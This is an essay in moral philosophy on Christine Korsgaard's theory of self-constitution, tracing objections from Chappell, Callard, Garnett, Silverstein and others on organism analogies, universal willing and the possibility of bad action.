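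The comparison with an organism explains why there need be no first maker, but not how an action can have an author that the same action creates. Four musicians who become a quartet by playing together might be a better comparison. No quartet existed before they played, yet the opening bar is the quartet's. The musicians were there beforehand, just as a human being with a body and impulses is there before the agent. This example fits Korsgaard's claim, but unlike an organism, a quartet doesn't feed itself.

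The organism model helps with Chappell's question of why a single action wouldn't complete self-constitution. Chappell answers that self-constitution is self-maintenance, which raises the question of what keeps undoing it. A giraffe needs another meal because its materials wear out, but a person's principles don't wear out in that way. On Korsgaard's view, a person keeps losing her unity because she goes on having impulses that she can notice and question. A woman who decided on Monday to tell her brother the truth may find on Wednesday that she would much rather not. She then has to "pull herself together", as Korsgaard likes to put it, and Monday's decision can't do that for her. So every action has to contribute to self-constitution, and none can complete it.

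A life like this sounds strenuous, and Chappell asks whether it leaves any time to be frivolous. Kant could reply that it does, within reason. But Chappell points out that people don't gravely decide to be frivolous; they just are when they haven't decided not to be. The comparison with an organism seems to help here. A giraffe keeps its ability to eat while it dozes. Similarly, a woman can waste an afternoon on a silly card game without making any decisions about it, as long as she would put the cards down if the kitchen caught fire.

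The comparison is less helpful when a person's values conflict. An animal whose organs work against one another is ill, but a man who has to choose between looking after his dying father and looking after his small daughter may be torn without anything being wrong with him. Chappell cites Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams for the idea that unifying one's moral life isn't always possible or rational.

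Korsgaard might answer that such conflicts could come only from a variety of values in the world, and that she doesn't believe in such values. Chappell doubts that this would be enough, because Korsgaard accepts that our experience of value *feels* like a response to something in the world, and it also feels like a response to things that conflict. Korsgaard could still say that the man needs to act as one person, whatever he feels, and that he can do so while regretting what he has to leave undone. That seems reasonable to ask of him, but it requires much less harmony than a healthy giraffe has.

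### Callard on becoming someone new

Callard asks how a person can acquire new values, as when someone bored by classical music works at it and comes to love it. She calls this self-creation. Her question differs from Korsgaard's, which is mainly how a human being can be one agent at all.

Callard argues first that nobody can acquire new values by stepping back and approving or disapproving of herself. She takes Korsgaard's work of the 1990s on practical identity to be one version of this idea. Suppose a man cares about his appearance, his independence and equality, and wonders whether his appearance really matters. If he asks this while still caring about it, that care biases his answer. If he asks what someone who cared only about independence and equality should think, the answer is about somebody else. If he concludes that his vanity fits badly with his other values and that he ought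 to drop it, he has only learned that he isn't as he should be, and he is still vain.

He could try to change himself, but Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson to this case. If his new value follows from values he already has, he is only working out what he was already committed to. If it doesn't, he has acquired it by accident or through somebody's influence, and it isn't his own doing. The same dilemma applies to any earlier self who chose the values he started with, and far enough back there was no self to choose them.

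Callard is criticising Korsgaard's earlier work, but the dilemma is also a problem for the organism as a model of self-creation. Callard contrasts two boats that philosophers often use as examples. The sailors on Theseus's ship keep it the same by replacing each rotten plank with another of similar shape and size. The sailors on Neurath's boat have to rebuild it at sea because they can never dock. The only rule is that people on board do the work, and Callard points out that they could gradually turn a rowing boat into a trireme, or even an aeroplane. A giraffe that replaces its worn-out tissue is like Theseus's ship. But aspirants, Callard's term for people working towards a value they don't yet fully grasp, have "a more ambitious goal than self-maintenance".

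Callard's solution is to give the later self authority over the earlier one. She thinks that the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, whereas most accounts of self-making assume that the earlier self sets the terms and the later self has to live up to them. A student who pinches herself to stay awake at a concert is showing that she doesn't yet appreciate the music. The pinching makes sense as a step towards listening without it, so the listener she hopes to become provides the standard for what she is doing now. The student's present desires can still cause her to go to the concert, so Callard isn't suggesting that the future causes the past. The student's future appreciation of music determines whether those desires were on the right track.

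This challenges the idea that an agent acts on principles that are already her own. Callard quotes Korsgaard's condition that a person acts rationally only when her action expresses "her own mental activity". The student might seem to fail this condition, because she can't yet say what is good about the music and so can't fully say why she is there. Callard replies that you can grasp a norm fully before you act, or grasp it partly, expecting to correct your understanding later. If a partial grasp is enough, the student's action is still her own.

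Korsgaard could accept all this and say that she was talking about the form of agency. On her view, a person has to keep acting on principles and hold together in doing so, but the particular things she cares about can change a great deal. Similarly, the sailors on Neurath's boat have to keep it afloat while they turn it into something else. The organism could be a model for how a person maintains her agency, and the rebuilding of the boat for how she transforms her values. This division seems right because she can do both at once.

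Chappell quotes Korsgaard's remark that a rational agent faces the task of "making something of yourself". If this includes developing new values, the model of an organism maintaining itself is not enough to explain it.

Korsgaard discusses people whose values change. Chappell recounts her discussion of Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who plans to give away the land he will own when he is older. He expects to be a conservative by then, so he makes the plan revocable only with his wife's consent and asks her never to give it. He tells her to think of him as dead if he loses his ideals. Korsgaard asks why he can't hold himself to the plan if his wife can. In her view, he shouldn't treat his later opinions as something to predict and guard against, as if they were another person's. She thinks he should ask now whether the older man would be right, and decide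 whether he identifies with his younger or older self.

That is good advice for the nobleman, who understands both sets of political opinions well enough to compare them. It is harder for the music student to follow, because she has to act before she can judge what the later listener will hear or whether that listener is right. A giraffe calf's species largely fixes the shape it will grow into, but the student has no such shape to settle whether she should become a lover of music.

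## 2004–2009: from instinct to self-given principles

Korsgaard thinks unity comes naturally to other animals but takes work for human beings, because people often have to decide whether to act on a desire. A hungry giraffe, for example, doesn't have to decide what to do about an acacia branch. Korsgaard described this difference in her 2004 lecture on animals, and in *Self-Constitution* she used it to argue that a person can be one agent only by acting on self-given principles.

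### How an animal can be an agent

Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that every action involves an incentive and a principle. An incentive is a perception or thought of an object as attractive or repellent in some particular way, for instance as edible, dangerous or interesting, which makes it occur to an agent to do something. A principle determines what the agent does, or tries to do, in response to that kind of incentive. In Korsgaard's example, a cat sees a mouse running along the wall, which gives it an incentive. The cat's principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, so it chases the mouse.

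Incentives and principles come in pairs, because an agent's principles determine what counts as an incentive for it. A cow's instincts give it no interest in mice. If a man's principle is to help people in need, seeing a stranger struggle to get a pram up the stairs will prompt him to help, while someone without that principle may only notice that the stairs are blocked.

The cat's principles are its instincts. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) argues that instinct shapes what an animal perceives as well as what it does. Perception evolved first in fairly simple creatures, which couldn't have collected neutral facts about their surroundings and worked out how to respond. Seeing would have been useless to them unless they already saw objects as things to eat, avoid or mate with. So she thinks an animal lives in a world where objects call for particular responses.

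An animal's response to an incentive is more than an effect of it. The smell of a baking pie can make a man's mouth water and bring him to the kitchen, but only the walk is an action. Korsgaard thinks the difference is that he grasps the walk as somehow appropriate, as something he has a reason to do. She admits that it is hard to say what this difference amounts to in an animal that has no idea of a reason, but she is sure there is one. She says that an animal acting on instinct automatically senses that its situation calls for the response.

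Korsgaard credits animals with a degree of autonomy because instinct comes between the incentive and the movement. Kohler, in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, explains that if the sight of a mouse moved a cat directly, the cat would be a puppet of its own perceptions. But the mouse moves the cat only because of the cat's instincts, which are part of how a cat is organised to keep itself going, so the chase comes from the whole cat. An animal is autonomous in that it acts on the laws of its own nature, which is why Korsgaard says that its instincts make up its will. A person is more autonomous because she can choose the laws she acts on.

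Plants also keep themselves going, but Korsgaard doesn't count them as agents, because perception doesn't guide their movements. Kohler doubts that action starts exactly where perception does. Korsgaard herself accepts that there is no sharp boundary between perceiving something and merely registering it, and the philosopher Tyler Burge finds "primitive agency" even in some movements that perception doesn't guide. Korsgaard could agree with Burge without weakening her argument about people, which depends only on the contrast with clear cases like the cat.

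### Intelligence and rationality

Korsgaard uses "instinct" for learned responses as well as inborn ones. A puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive will see both as things to avoid, and she calls this ability to add new responses intelligence. She distinguishes it from rationality, the ability to notice what is moving you and ask whether it should. The puppy sees the porcupine as something to avoid but isn't aware of its own inclination to avoid porcupines, so it can't wonder whether it is being overcautious. Kohler describes the limit in terms of means and ends. An animal can choose between hiding places, but it has no control over what makes a hiding place worth choosing.

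On this account, an animal could be very intelligent without being rational. The philosopher Mary Midgley used "intelligent" and "rational" as synonyms, and so wondered how intelligent an animal has to be to have moral standing on Kant's view. Korsgaard thinks this confuses two different abilities, though they help each other. After a few stings, an intelligent animal may learn to avoid anything that looks like a bee. Someone who can think about the connection between bees and stings can ask whether all striped insects sting, and find out. Korsgaard suspects that this ability is one reason human beings seem so much more intelligent than other animals.

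Rationality also brings a new kind of self-control. When a fox leaves a chicken alone because it is afraid of the dog, one instinctive response has merely proved stronger than another. A person, however, can refuse to act on an inclination because she judges that it would be wrong. Korsgaard believes that only human beings can do this, but she treats it as an empirical question and allows that other species may turn out to be rational too.

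### The expulsion from the garden

In an essay on the beginning of human history, Kant retells the Garden of Eden story as an account of how people became self-conscious. In Korsgaard's version, instinct draws Eve to pears. Eve becomes aware of this, notices that apples are like pears, and tries one. This is the first choice in history that instinct doesn't govern. People then learn to hold back their impulses, and so discover romantic love and the sense of beauty. They learn to think about the future and realize that they will die. Finally, Adam tells a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use, and begins to think of himself and other rational beings as ends in themselves.

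In the sixth chapter of *Self-Constitution*, "Expulsion from the Garden", Korsgaard focuses on what people lost by leaving. In a passage that Chappell quotes, she says that an animal nearly always knows already what to do, because its instincts structure what it perceives, but she tells the reader, "You are not so lucky." Suppose a woman out walking hears a growl and feels an urge to run. A deer in her place would already be running. But because she is aware of the urge, she can ask whether to act on it, since it might be safer to stand still. For a moment, the urge is separate from the part of her that will decide. Korsgaard tells the reader that in this position you "must pull yourself together by making a choice".

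Even if the urge conflicts with nothing else the woman wants, she still has to decide whether to run, because noticing the urge is enough to separate her from it. So a person would have to unify herself even if her desires never conflicted.

Korsgaard thinks that once people notice that they are perceiving the world, they have to fit their experiences together into a picture of it, just as they have to turn their desires and fears into a single response. On her view, a growl that would simply make a deer run gives a person a reason to run only if she endorses it as one. Other philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Tim Scanlon, think that reasons are there for us to recognise. Korsgaard finds it suspiciously lucky that creatures who can't act without reasons should find so many of them.

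The woman needs a principle to decide by, and Korsgaard again holds that it must be her own. Instinct can't supply it, since she is asking whether to follow her instinct. Unlike the cat, which has the principles that hold it together by nature, a person has to give herself such principles. The woman may well have learned her principle from her parents, but she has to accept it for herself now.

Awareness alone wouldn't put anyone in this position, since we can imagine a creature that is aware of its urges but can do nothing about them. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel says that our reflective consciousness also involves something that deserves to be called freedom.

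Korsgaard doesn't offer the garden as history, but in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010) she does speculate about how people came to be moved by the thought that they ought to do something. Drawing on Nietzsche and Freud, she suggests that people may have turned their instincts for dominance inwards. This might explain how they came to give themselves orders, but her argument about principles still has to explain why those orders have any authority.

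Philosophers disagree about what "stepping back" from a desire involves. Pendlebury (2025) describes critics who object that the image makes a person's desires look like brute impulses alien to her rational mind. Many of these critics also doubt that Korsgaard means this, and her account of incentives suggests that she need not hold this view. A father who hears his son crying sees the boy as someone to comfort, which already has the form of a possible reason. He can then ask whether to go in or let the boy settle by himself. If desires already have this form, it is misleading to call them a heap, because nothing about a brick in a heap determines where it belongs in a wall.

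### Why nobody can will for one occasion only

A person has to decide on some principle, but so far the principle might cover only the case in front of her. Korsgaard uses the name "particularistic willing" for choosing an act for this occasion only, with no commitment about any other case. She argues that nobody can will in this way. In *Self-Constitution* the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A movement is a person's action only if she causes it, working as a whole, rather than something at work in her.
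2. So she must be distinct from the impulse she acts on. If there were nothing to her except the impulse, the impulse would be the only cause.
3. She is distinct from it only if she chooses to act on it, and choosing requires a principle that she regards as her own.
4. A principle applies to every case of a certain kind, so it must be able to apply again.
5. If she wills for this case only, she has no such principle. There is nothing to her at this moment except this impulse, and nothing to her at the next moment except the next one.
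6. In that case nobody is there to act, and one impulse after another simply moves her body.
7. So to act at all she must will universally, which means treating her act as worth doing for the sake of its end whenever the circumstances are relevantly similar.

The first premise comes from Korsgaard's Constitutional Model, which holds that an action comes from the whole person. She supports the third premise by asking what happens when desires conflict. Suppose a man wants to finish his crossword but also wants to ring his sister before she goes to bed, and he rings her because he thinks people matter more than puzzles. If he regarded this principle as a third force, added to his desire to ring her, he would only be watching two forces defeat one. To see the phone call as his own doing, he has to regard the principle as representing him.

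*The Sources of Normativity* contains an earlier version of the argument. In a passage quoted in *Agency and Responsibility*, Korsgaard writes that if all a person's decisions were one-off, there would be "no identifiable difference between my acting and an assortment of first-order impulses" taking effect in her body.

Korsgaard doesn't expect anyone who wills a principle universally to foresee every case. Suppose a woman whose principle is to keep her promises misses an appointment with a friend because she stays with a man who has collapsed in front of her. If her principle were merely a generalisation, she could say that it doesn't always hold, but if she wills it universally, she has to revise it to allow for emergencies next week as well as today. Korsgaard calls such a principle "provisionally universal", a phrase Garnett quotes in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*.

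### Jeremy's evening

Korsgaard's example of someone who follows each new impulse is Jeremy, a college student. One evening he sits down to study for an exam, but he feels restless and goes out for a walk. He sees an enticing title in a bookshop window and goes in, but before he finds the book he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. While he waits for the beer, the noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without it, in too much pain to study. Each impulse has led him to do something that defeated the one before, so by the end he hasn't studied, looked at the book or drunk the beer, and he has hardly had a walk.

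Korsgaard classes Jeremy as a democratic soul, after the man in Plato's *Republic* who gives all his desires an equal turn. Chappell uses him to illustrate particularistic willing, understandably, since nothing he decides has any hold on him half an hour later. But as Garnett points out, Korsgaard says that someone who acts on an inclination simply because he has it has adopted a universal principle. Jeremy treats every inclination as a reason, and he will do the same tomorrow.

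To will for one occasion only, Jeremy would have to be in a much worse state. He couldn't have left his desk thinking that restlessness is a reason to go for a walk, because that thought would apply to other evenings too. He couldn't even have thought that he does whatever he feels like. Restlessness would have been followed by walking, and then the sight of a book by going into a shop. An observer might see exactly the same evening, but on Korsgaard's view there would be no agent who did any of it.

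The argument rules out much less than it seems to. Jeremy still counts as an agent, though one with a poor principle, and Korsgaard has to explain what is wrong with him in some other way. She says he is almost completely incapable of effective action. Garnett replies that Jeremy doesn't fail to take the means to his ends, because he drops each end as soon as he wants something else more. A far more sensible Jeremy could have the same evening. Suppose the book is a rare edition he has been hunting for as a present for his father, and he hopes to win Neil's love. He then has good reasons both to stop for the book and to leave it for Neil, and he still goes home with a headache and nothing done.

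The two Jeremys do differ. If somebody had texted about a party across town, the first would probably have gone, whereas the second would have had a reason to ignore the message. The second Jeremy seems to have the kind of unity Korsgaard has in mind. But this unity depends on which principle a person has, and the argument against particularistic willing requires only that he have some principle.

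Garnett also questions the argument itself, because people can identify with desires as well as principles. A man may want to act on his generous impulses and not on his spiteful ones, and feel that this wish represents him. Korsgaard might answer that he could step back from the wish and see it as one more force in him. But he could also step back from a principle, and from any further principle he used to assess it. She has argued elsewhere that this regress ends with principles that are constitutive of rational activity. Garnett replies that she can't rely on that here, because she is still trying to establish that action requires principles. In practice, he thinks, most people stop reflecting when they have to act, and act on whatever they identify with at that point.

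Garnett borrows a case from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption. But she can't bring herself to sign the papers, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She doesn't will that other mothers do the same, or that she do it again with some future child. Garnett asks why we must deny that she is an agent.

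Korsgaard considers something like this in a footnote, where she imagines someone who says of each impulse in turn, "I am the one who acts on that incentive." By "that incentive" he could only mean the one he is acting on now, so he would be saying that he acts on whatever he is acting on. Garnett answers that the mother can describe her desire by its type, as a desire to keep her child, and still want to act only on this instance of it. In the same way, a toddler can know that his blanket is a blanket and not want another exactly like it.

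Korsgaard could say that the mother has a principle after all. If the same papers came back next week, she would presumably refuse again. Someone who didn't care whether she signed them next week would hardly have decided to keep her child. Her will would then cover other occasions, though all of them concern one child. This reply is plausible, but it makes universality very easy to achieve. It gives the mother some unity over time but has no bearing on what she owes anyone else.

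### Efficacy and autonomy

In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) says that to be an agent is to be "autonomously efficacious". An agent is efficacious if it can bring about its ends, and autonomous if it is itself the source of what it does. She derives one of Kant's two imperatives from efficacy and the other from autonomy.

Efficacy yields the hypothetical imperative, because you can bring about an end only through some means. A man who wills to be healthy, and can't be healthy without exercise, is committed to exercising, whereas merely wishing to be healthy wouldn't commit him to anything. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) argues that Kant went wrong by tracing the force of "you ought to exercise" to the desire for health. The man's reason to exercise comes from willing the end. If he had a duty to look after his health, he would have a reason to exercise whether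 or not he wanted to be healthy.

Korsgaard derives the categorical imperative from autonomy through her argument against particularistic willing. For the effects of an action to be the agent's own, she has to act on a universal principle she has chosen. Kant thought that the categorical imperative needed a special proof and the hypothetical imperative didn't, but Korsgaard treats them alike. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who will an end that requires exercise, but the general principle of taking the means to your ends applies to every rational agent, whatever her ends are. Anyone who accepts this general principle because it is part of what acting involves can't object in principle to the same kind of argument for the categorical imperative.

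Kohler explains that other animals are subject to both standards without knowing it. A cat that pounces too late has acted ineffectively, and a cat that slides off a wet roof hasn't acted at all. Because people reflect, they have to meet these standards by finding principles that can do for them what instinct does for the cat. Here Korsgaard connects the organism directly with Kant's imperatives. But the comparison explains only why a person needs principles of her own, not which principles would work.

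### From one's own cases to everyone's

Korsgaard still distinguishes the categorical imperative from the moral law, which requires maxims that all rational beings could act on together. In *Self-Constitution* she admits that her arguments about willing don't obviously establish the moral law. To establish it, she has to show that a person's law must range over all rational beings and that people can share the reasons it gives.

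Korsgaard distinguishes a principle that could be a law for all rational beings from one that must be, so extending a law to everybody wouldn't turn every maxim into a duty. A maxim becomes a duty when it would be wrong not to act on it. A man who goes for a walk to clear his head relies only on the idea that anybody in his position could do so.

Kahn argues in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* that the categorical imperative, without the moral law, has no force as a norm. Kahn is criticising an earlier argument of Korsgaard's about freedom, which she illustrates by imagining that a device in your brain determines everything you think today. You decide to work, then realise that the device must have made you decide this. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise that the device must have caused that too. Trying to outguess it won't help you decide anything,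 so you have to choose as if you were free. Korsgaard argues that a free will acts on a law of its own, and that the categorical imperative requires only that it have one.

Kahn replies with a dilemma. If people are free in this sense, they always will their maxims as universal laws. If they aren't, they never do. Either way, the principle gives them no guidance. Someone who follows every passing desire satisfies it, and so does an egoist. Kahn doesn't think the argument against particularistic willing affects this point. That seems right, since Jeremy passes that test too. So Korsgaard's conclusions about morality depend on what she says about other people.

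Korsgaard sees that a law must do more than apply to everyone. In an example that Garnett quotes, two people want the same object, and one thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. If he universalises, he has to admit that his rival has a reason to shoot him. He can consistently admit this and conclude that he had better shoot first. His reason is private, meaning it has force only for him. She compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are much alike, though each of us must have our own. A public reason has force for other people as well, so the rival's reason to stay alive would count for the man holding the gun.

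Korsgaard argues that a person needs public reasons in order to be one agent over time. The young Russian nobleman who arranges to give away his estates treats the reasons of his older, conservative self as obstacles rather than as reasons. In a passage that Garnett quotes, Korsgaard describes his soul as in a state of civil war. To avoid this, a person has to let the reasons of her past and future selves count for her now. Korsgaard writes that "shared normative force is the glue that holds an agent together". On her view, reasons that can have this force between different times in one life can also have it between people.

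Korsgaard makes a similar argument about belief. If you treat having seen a tree as a reason to believe it is there, you have to suppose that you would see it again if you came back tomorrow and nothing had changed. You then also have to suppose that somebody else standing in the same place would see it, because in both cases only the position of the observer is different. So reasons for belief are public. This is convincing about trees, because everyone can see the same tree. It is less clear what the shared object would be when two people want different things.

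Her discussion of honesty, which Chappell quotes, also moves from the self to others. Suppose you resolve to believe whatever it would be most useful to believe. To find out what that is, you need the truth, so you can't govern your own thinking by usefulness. Korsgaard adds that you have no reason to treat other people differently from yourself where the truth is concerned, which would mean that you can't decide by usefulness whether to tell them the truth either. The argument about your own thinking is hard to reject. But a man who lies to a buyer about his car can still think clearly, so the case against lying to others depends entirely on Korsgaard's added claim.

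Garnett objects to the argument about unity over time. Even an admirable person may have good evidence that her character will decay, and she may then have a duty to limit the harm her later self could do. She would be plotting against her future self much as the nobleman does. Korsgaard could reply that this woman expects to become irrational, whereas the nobleman only expects his values to change. But Garnett points out that the nobleman can also judge his later self irrational, even if his reasons are private. Suppose he believes that every nobleman has a reason to give his own land to his own serfs. Each nobleman has his own such reason, but the nobleman's reason still applies to him when he is old. If he then keeps his land, he will be irrational by the standard he accepts now.

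A person can hold himself to one standard for life without sharing any reasons with other people. Cohen's Mafioso may do this, if his code gives each Mafioso reasons of his own that last as long as he does. Korsgaard could reply that, when they deliberate, a person today and the same person in thirty years are as separate as two people, so whatever joins them could join anybody. Her 1989 paper makes this reply hard to accept. She said there that a person has to identify with her future because she has one body and one life to lead. Two strangers who want the same object don't share a body or a life. If they need to build a bridge or bring up a child together, they will need some reasons that count for both. That would support morality among people who have something to do together, which is much less than a law for all rational beings.

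The argument also depends on what Korsgaard means by unity. Garnett observes that a terrorist organisation can be united in its ideology but divided in its structure. The architect Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts wouldn't fit together in the usual way, but that doesn't make it defective. The parts of a house do need to be joined in some sense, and presumably the same is true of an agent. Korsgaard has to show that the unity people get from the moral law is the same unity they need in order to act, and Garnett doesn't think she has.

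Chappell raises a similar difficulty about the painter Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti. He seems to have become more unified around his own principles by leaving, yet he treated his family badly. Chappell thinks Korsgaard would tell him to decide which Gauguin is the real one: the man who made a marriage vow, or the man who now believes he misunderstood himself when he made it. Perhaps nothing would then rule out his going. Chappell finds this appealing but doubts that it is a Kantian argument, because being true to oneself is at least as much an existentialist ideal. If only Gauguin's own unity matters, it is hard to see why he must take into account his wife's reasons for wanting him to stay.

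## 2006–2019: bad action and indifference to agency

Some of Korsgaard's critics doubt that her theory allows for bad actions, such as Gauguin's leaving his wife if he owed it to her to stay. If an action is what unifies an agent, a movement that fails to unify anyone isn't an action, so there is nothing to blame. David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. He asked why anybody should care about being an agent, even if agents have to unify themselves. Both objections are awkward for the organism model. An animal that completely fails to maintain itself is dead rather than living badly, and an animal doesn't need the kind of reason Enoch asks for to go on being an animal.

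### If it doesn't unify, it isn't an action

In her 1999 paper, Korsgaard traces the problem of bad action in Plato and Kant to a step they share. Each says what makes a movement belong to the whole person, and then argues that only good acts meet this condition. For Plato these are just acts, and for Kant they are acts on maxims that could be universal laws. This explains why an act has to be good, but it also seems to imply that bad acts aren't acts at all. A thief who picks a stranger's pocket, for example, would not count as having acted.

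Silverstein poses a dilemma for Korsgaard's claim that good actions are those that constitute their agents well. If "well" means "successfully", a bad action would fail to constitute its agent, so on her view it wouldn't be an action. If it means that the action also meets some further standard, bad actions are possible, but they are bad because they fail a standard that isn't part of what acting is. The thief could then ask why he should care about that standard, and the regress of "why should I?" would start again.

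Korsgaard accepts that a standard nobody can violate isn't a norm, so she can't simply deny that people act badly. Silverstein thinks her argument against particularistic willing leads to the same problem, because if the only alternative to willing a universal law is not willing at all, no genuine action can violate the categorical imperative.

Silverstein also uses the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that theories like this end up "pulling the claws" of the criticism they are supposed to support. A constitutivist can always tell an offender that he is "not one of us", but Railton calls this "xenophobia, not criticism". It may be true that the thief isn't an agent, but telling him so is no more an accusation than telling a tourist that she isn't a citizen.

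### A little less of an action

Korsgaard replies that agency comes in degrees. In a passage Silverstein quotes, she says that an action that does a poorer job of unifying the person is "to that extent less of an action". An eye that can make out only light and shadow is still an eye, though a poor one. Similarly, a thief who plans his evening and keeps his nerve is enough of an agent for us to blame him, even if he is less of one than he could be.

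Silverstein finds that this only partly solves the problem. A man who thinks whales are fish fully believes it, and he is completely wrong. But no action could be completely bad while still being fully an action, because on Korsgaard's view whatever makes behaviour an action also makes it good to the same extent.

Silverstein's other answer, which is more damaging, is that the standard for actions applies only to actions. If a terrible act is barely an action, the standard barely applies to it, so the worse the act, the less it matters that it falls short. If planning a massacre is a more defective action than cheating at cards, the planner would be less open to criticism than the cheat. Silverstein says Korsgaard sees and welcomes this consequence. He thinks it makes her theory less attractive, because people turned to constitutivism for a kind of criticism that offenders couldn't dismiss.

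As Silverstein points out, Aristotle didn't think that things belong to their kinds by degrees. In the *Categories* he says that one man is not more a man than another. Korsgaard's view is closer to Plato's. In a note to her 2019 paper, she calls it a kind of Platonism, on which an object gets its identity by participating in a form that represents a perfect version of it.

Organisms seem to fit Aristotle's view better. A giraffe with pneumonia is still fully a giraffe, and a vet judges it by the full standard for giraffes until it dies. If agents were like this, a cruel man would be fully an agent and fully subject to the standards of agency. But Korsgaard would have to give up the idea that what makes something an action also makes it a good one. Silverstein thinks constitutivists should separate the two anyway. One way is to say that a house is *for* sheltering people, whether or not it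 does. Even then, he argues, they would need a separate account of what a reason is.

Korsgaard could also say that the standard applies to what people are trying to do. In 1999 she wrote that even a corrupt and clumsy builder has to try to build a good house, since there is no other way to try to build a house. Acting badly is likewise the same activity as acting well, done badly. This helps with Silverstein's point about degrees, because a standard can apply in full to an attempt that hardly succeeds. But the builder exists whether or not he succeeds in building the house, and when someone fails to unify herself, it's harder to say who was trying. One possible answer is that a person could try to act with whatever unity she has left from before, as the sick giraffe fights its infection with whatever parts of it still work. This would allow for a great deal of bad action, as long as she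 had some unity to begin with.

### Living under the wrong law

Degrees measure how bad an action can be but don't explain what is wrong with it. Korsgaard's fuller answer is that someone can govern herself by the wrong law. Similarly, a legislature can pass an unjust law by the correct procedure, and the supreme court can uphold it. The city can still act because its constitution works, but it acts unjustly. A city can therefore be far from perfectly just without being in a civil war.

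Kant says something similar in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). He thinks a bad person acts on a principle of self-love, which puts his inclinations ahead of morality, rather than simply being pushed about by his desires. To explain how acting on such a principle could be defective, Korsgaard describes a woman called Harriet, based on Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. This Harriet has normal powers of reflection and full civil rights in a modern democracy, but whenever she has an important decision to make, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Emma doesn't cause Harriet's movements, because Harriet chooses to follow her advice. But Harriet hardly governs herself, since she gets her law from somebody else. A person who acts from self-love follows his desires in much the same way as Harriet follows Emma's advice.

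Korsgaard thinks Kant should have distinguished between following the desire of the moment and seeking the most satisfaction over a lifetime. Plato's *Republic* draws this distinction and others in its account of four bad constitutions a city or soul can have.

Honour unifies the timocratic soul. The timocratic man loves the look of goodness almost as if it were goodness itself, and this keeps him in order until doing the right thing looks shameful. If he has been fighting for his city's sake and surrender would now be best for it, he may be too attached to the glamour of fighting on to give up.

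Prudence and a love of money hold the oligarchic soul together. An oligarchic man satisfies his necessary desires and suppresses the luxurious ones because they are expensive, not because they are bad. Plato says that such a man is in a way two people, and Korsgaard compares him to a city in which the rich rule over resentful workers. He may live quietly and frugally for years, then lose control of himself the first time he is alone in a casino.

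Jeremy, who has a democratic soul, follows only the principle of letting each desire have its turn. Another student with the same principle might have a good evening if his desires happened to fit together. Korsgaard faults the principle for relying on this luck, because a person who follows it has no way of making his desires fit.

One obsession rules the tyrannical soul, and everything else in the person serves it. Korsgaard admits that, unlike the other three, this soul doesn't depend on luck for its unity. In what she calls only a sketch, she suggests that the tyrant is like a psychotic who can organise everything else around a delusion but loses his grip on the world by doing so.

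On Korsgaard's account, a bad action is still an action because it comes from a principle by which a person governs himself. In the timocratic, oligarchic and democratic souls, it is defective because the person stays unified only in favorable circumstances. Korsgaard considers the obvious reply that one might as well be an oligarch, who will stay unified most of the time and save a lot of money.

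Korsgaard's answer draws on a challenge in the *Republic*. Glaucon, one of Plato's brothers, asks Socrates to show that it is better to be just even if everyone thinks you unjust and tortures you for it. Korsgaard thinks this is a fair thing to ask, because nobody can commit herself to justice by committing to be just except when things get rough. A decent woman who reveals a fugitive's hiding place under torture has failed to keep her commitment, but this doesn't show that the commitment was conditional. Korsgaard then makes the stronger claim that justice is the condition of being able to hold yourself together as an agent, so the just life is the only one that anybody can choose.

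Withstanding the rack doesn't distinguish justice from its rivals, though. Gangsters have also kept silent under brutal questioning, and Cohen's Mafioso may be as firmly committed to his code as the just woman is to justice. Another difficulty is the modern egoist, who seeks the greatest satisfaction of her own interests over time. Several people told Korsgaard that this egoist needn't have the oligarch's weakness, since she can give her luxurious desires their share. Korsgaard conceded that her own remarks suggested this. She replied that a full answer would have to consider whether anyone can state egoism as a coherent principle, and left that to another paper.

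It is also unclear why someone who models agency on the organism should object to unity that depends on circumstances. A giraffe needs rain and acacia trees to maintain itself, and we don't consider that a defect. Korsgaard could answer that a giraffe with a weak heart is defective even if no lion ever chases it, and that the oligarch has a weakness of this kind. This seems right, but the weak heart is a defect because running from lions is a normal part of a giraffe's life. Plato's just man has to stay unified whatever happens to him, which no animal can do.

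### The efficient tyrant and the painter in Tahiti

Suppose a dictator's only aim is to stay in power. He gets up early, reads every report and rules until he dies at ninety. He doesn't seem out of touch with the world, since he needs to know who is plotting against him and whether the harvest has failed. Dictators often do lose touch, because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth, but a careful one can plant informers. His failure would then depend on circumstances, as the oligarch's does. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, argues more generally that people often plan their evil acts carefully and may be well-unified agents by Korsgaard's own description.

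Chappell defends Korsgaard by pointing out that the best examples of dynamic villains, such as Milton's Satan and Vito Corleone in *The Godfather*, are fictional. Hitler stayed in bed until ten, ranted at his generals in the morning and slept in the afternoon. His deputy Himmler had no idea how to run a government or an army and preferred designing uniforms and medals. Chappell admits in a note that the description of Hitler is of his later years and that he may have been more effective in the 1930s. Chappell thinks most of history's tragedies happen when efficient, honest people obey wicked, ineffectual ones.

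The officials who drew up timetables for the deportation trains acted wickedly and very effectively. Korsgaard could say that, like Harriet, they let somebody else supply their law. That is plausible, but it makes them defective only in autonomy, since they achieved their ends. It also doesn't cover the dictator, who takes orders from nobody. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that a theory of action meant to be comprehensive fails on its own terms if it can't account for something morally important, such as evil.

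Gauguin is a harder case than the dictator because he isn't especially wicked. Chappell distinguishes Gauguin's Platonic integrity, which is the unity he gets from living by his own principles, from his moral integrity. Going to Tahiti seems to increase the first and reduce the second. Chappell thinks this looks like proof that the two are different, even if they usually go together.

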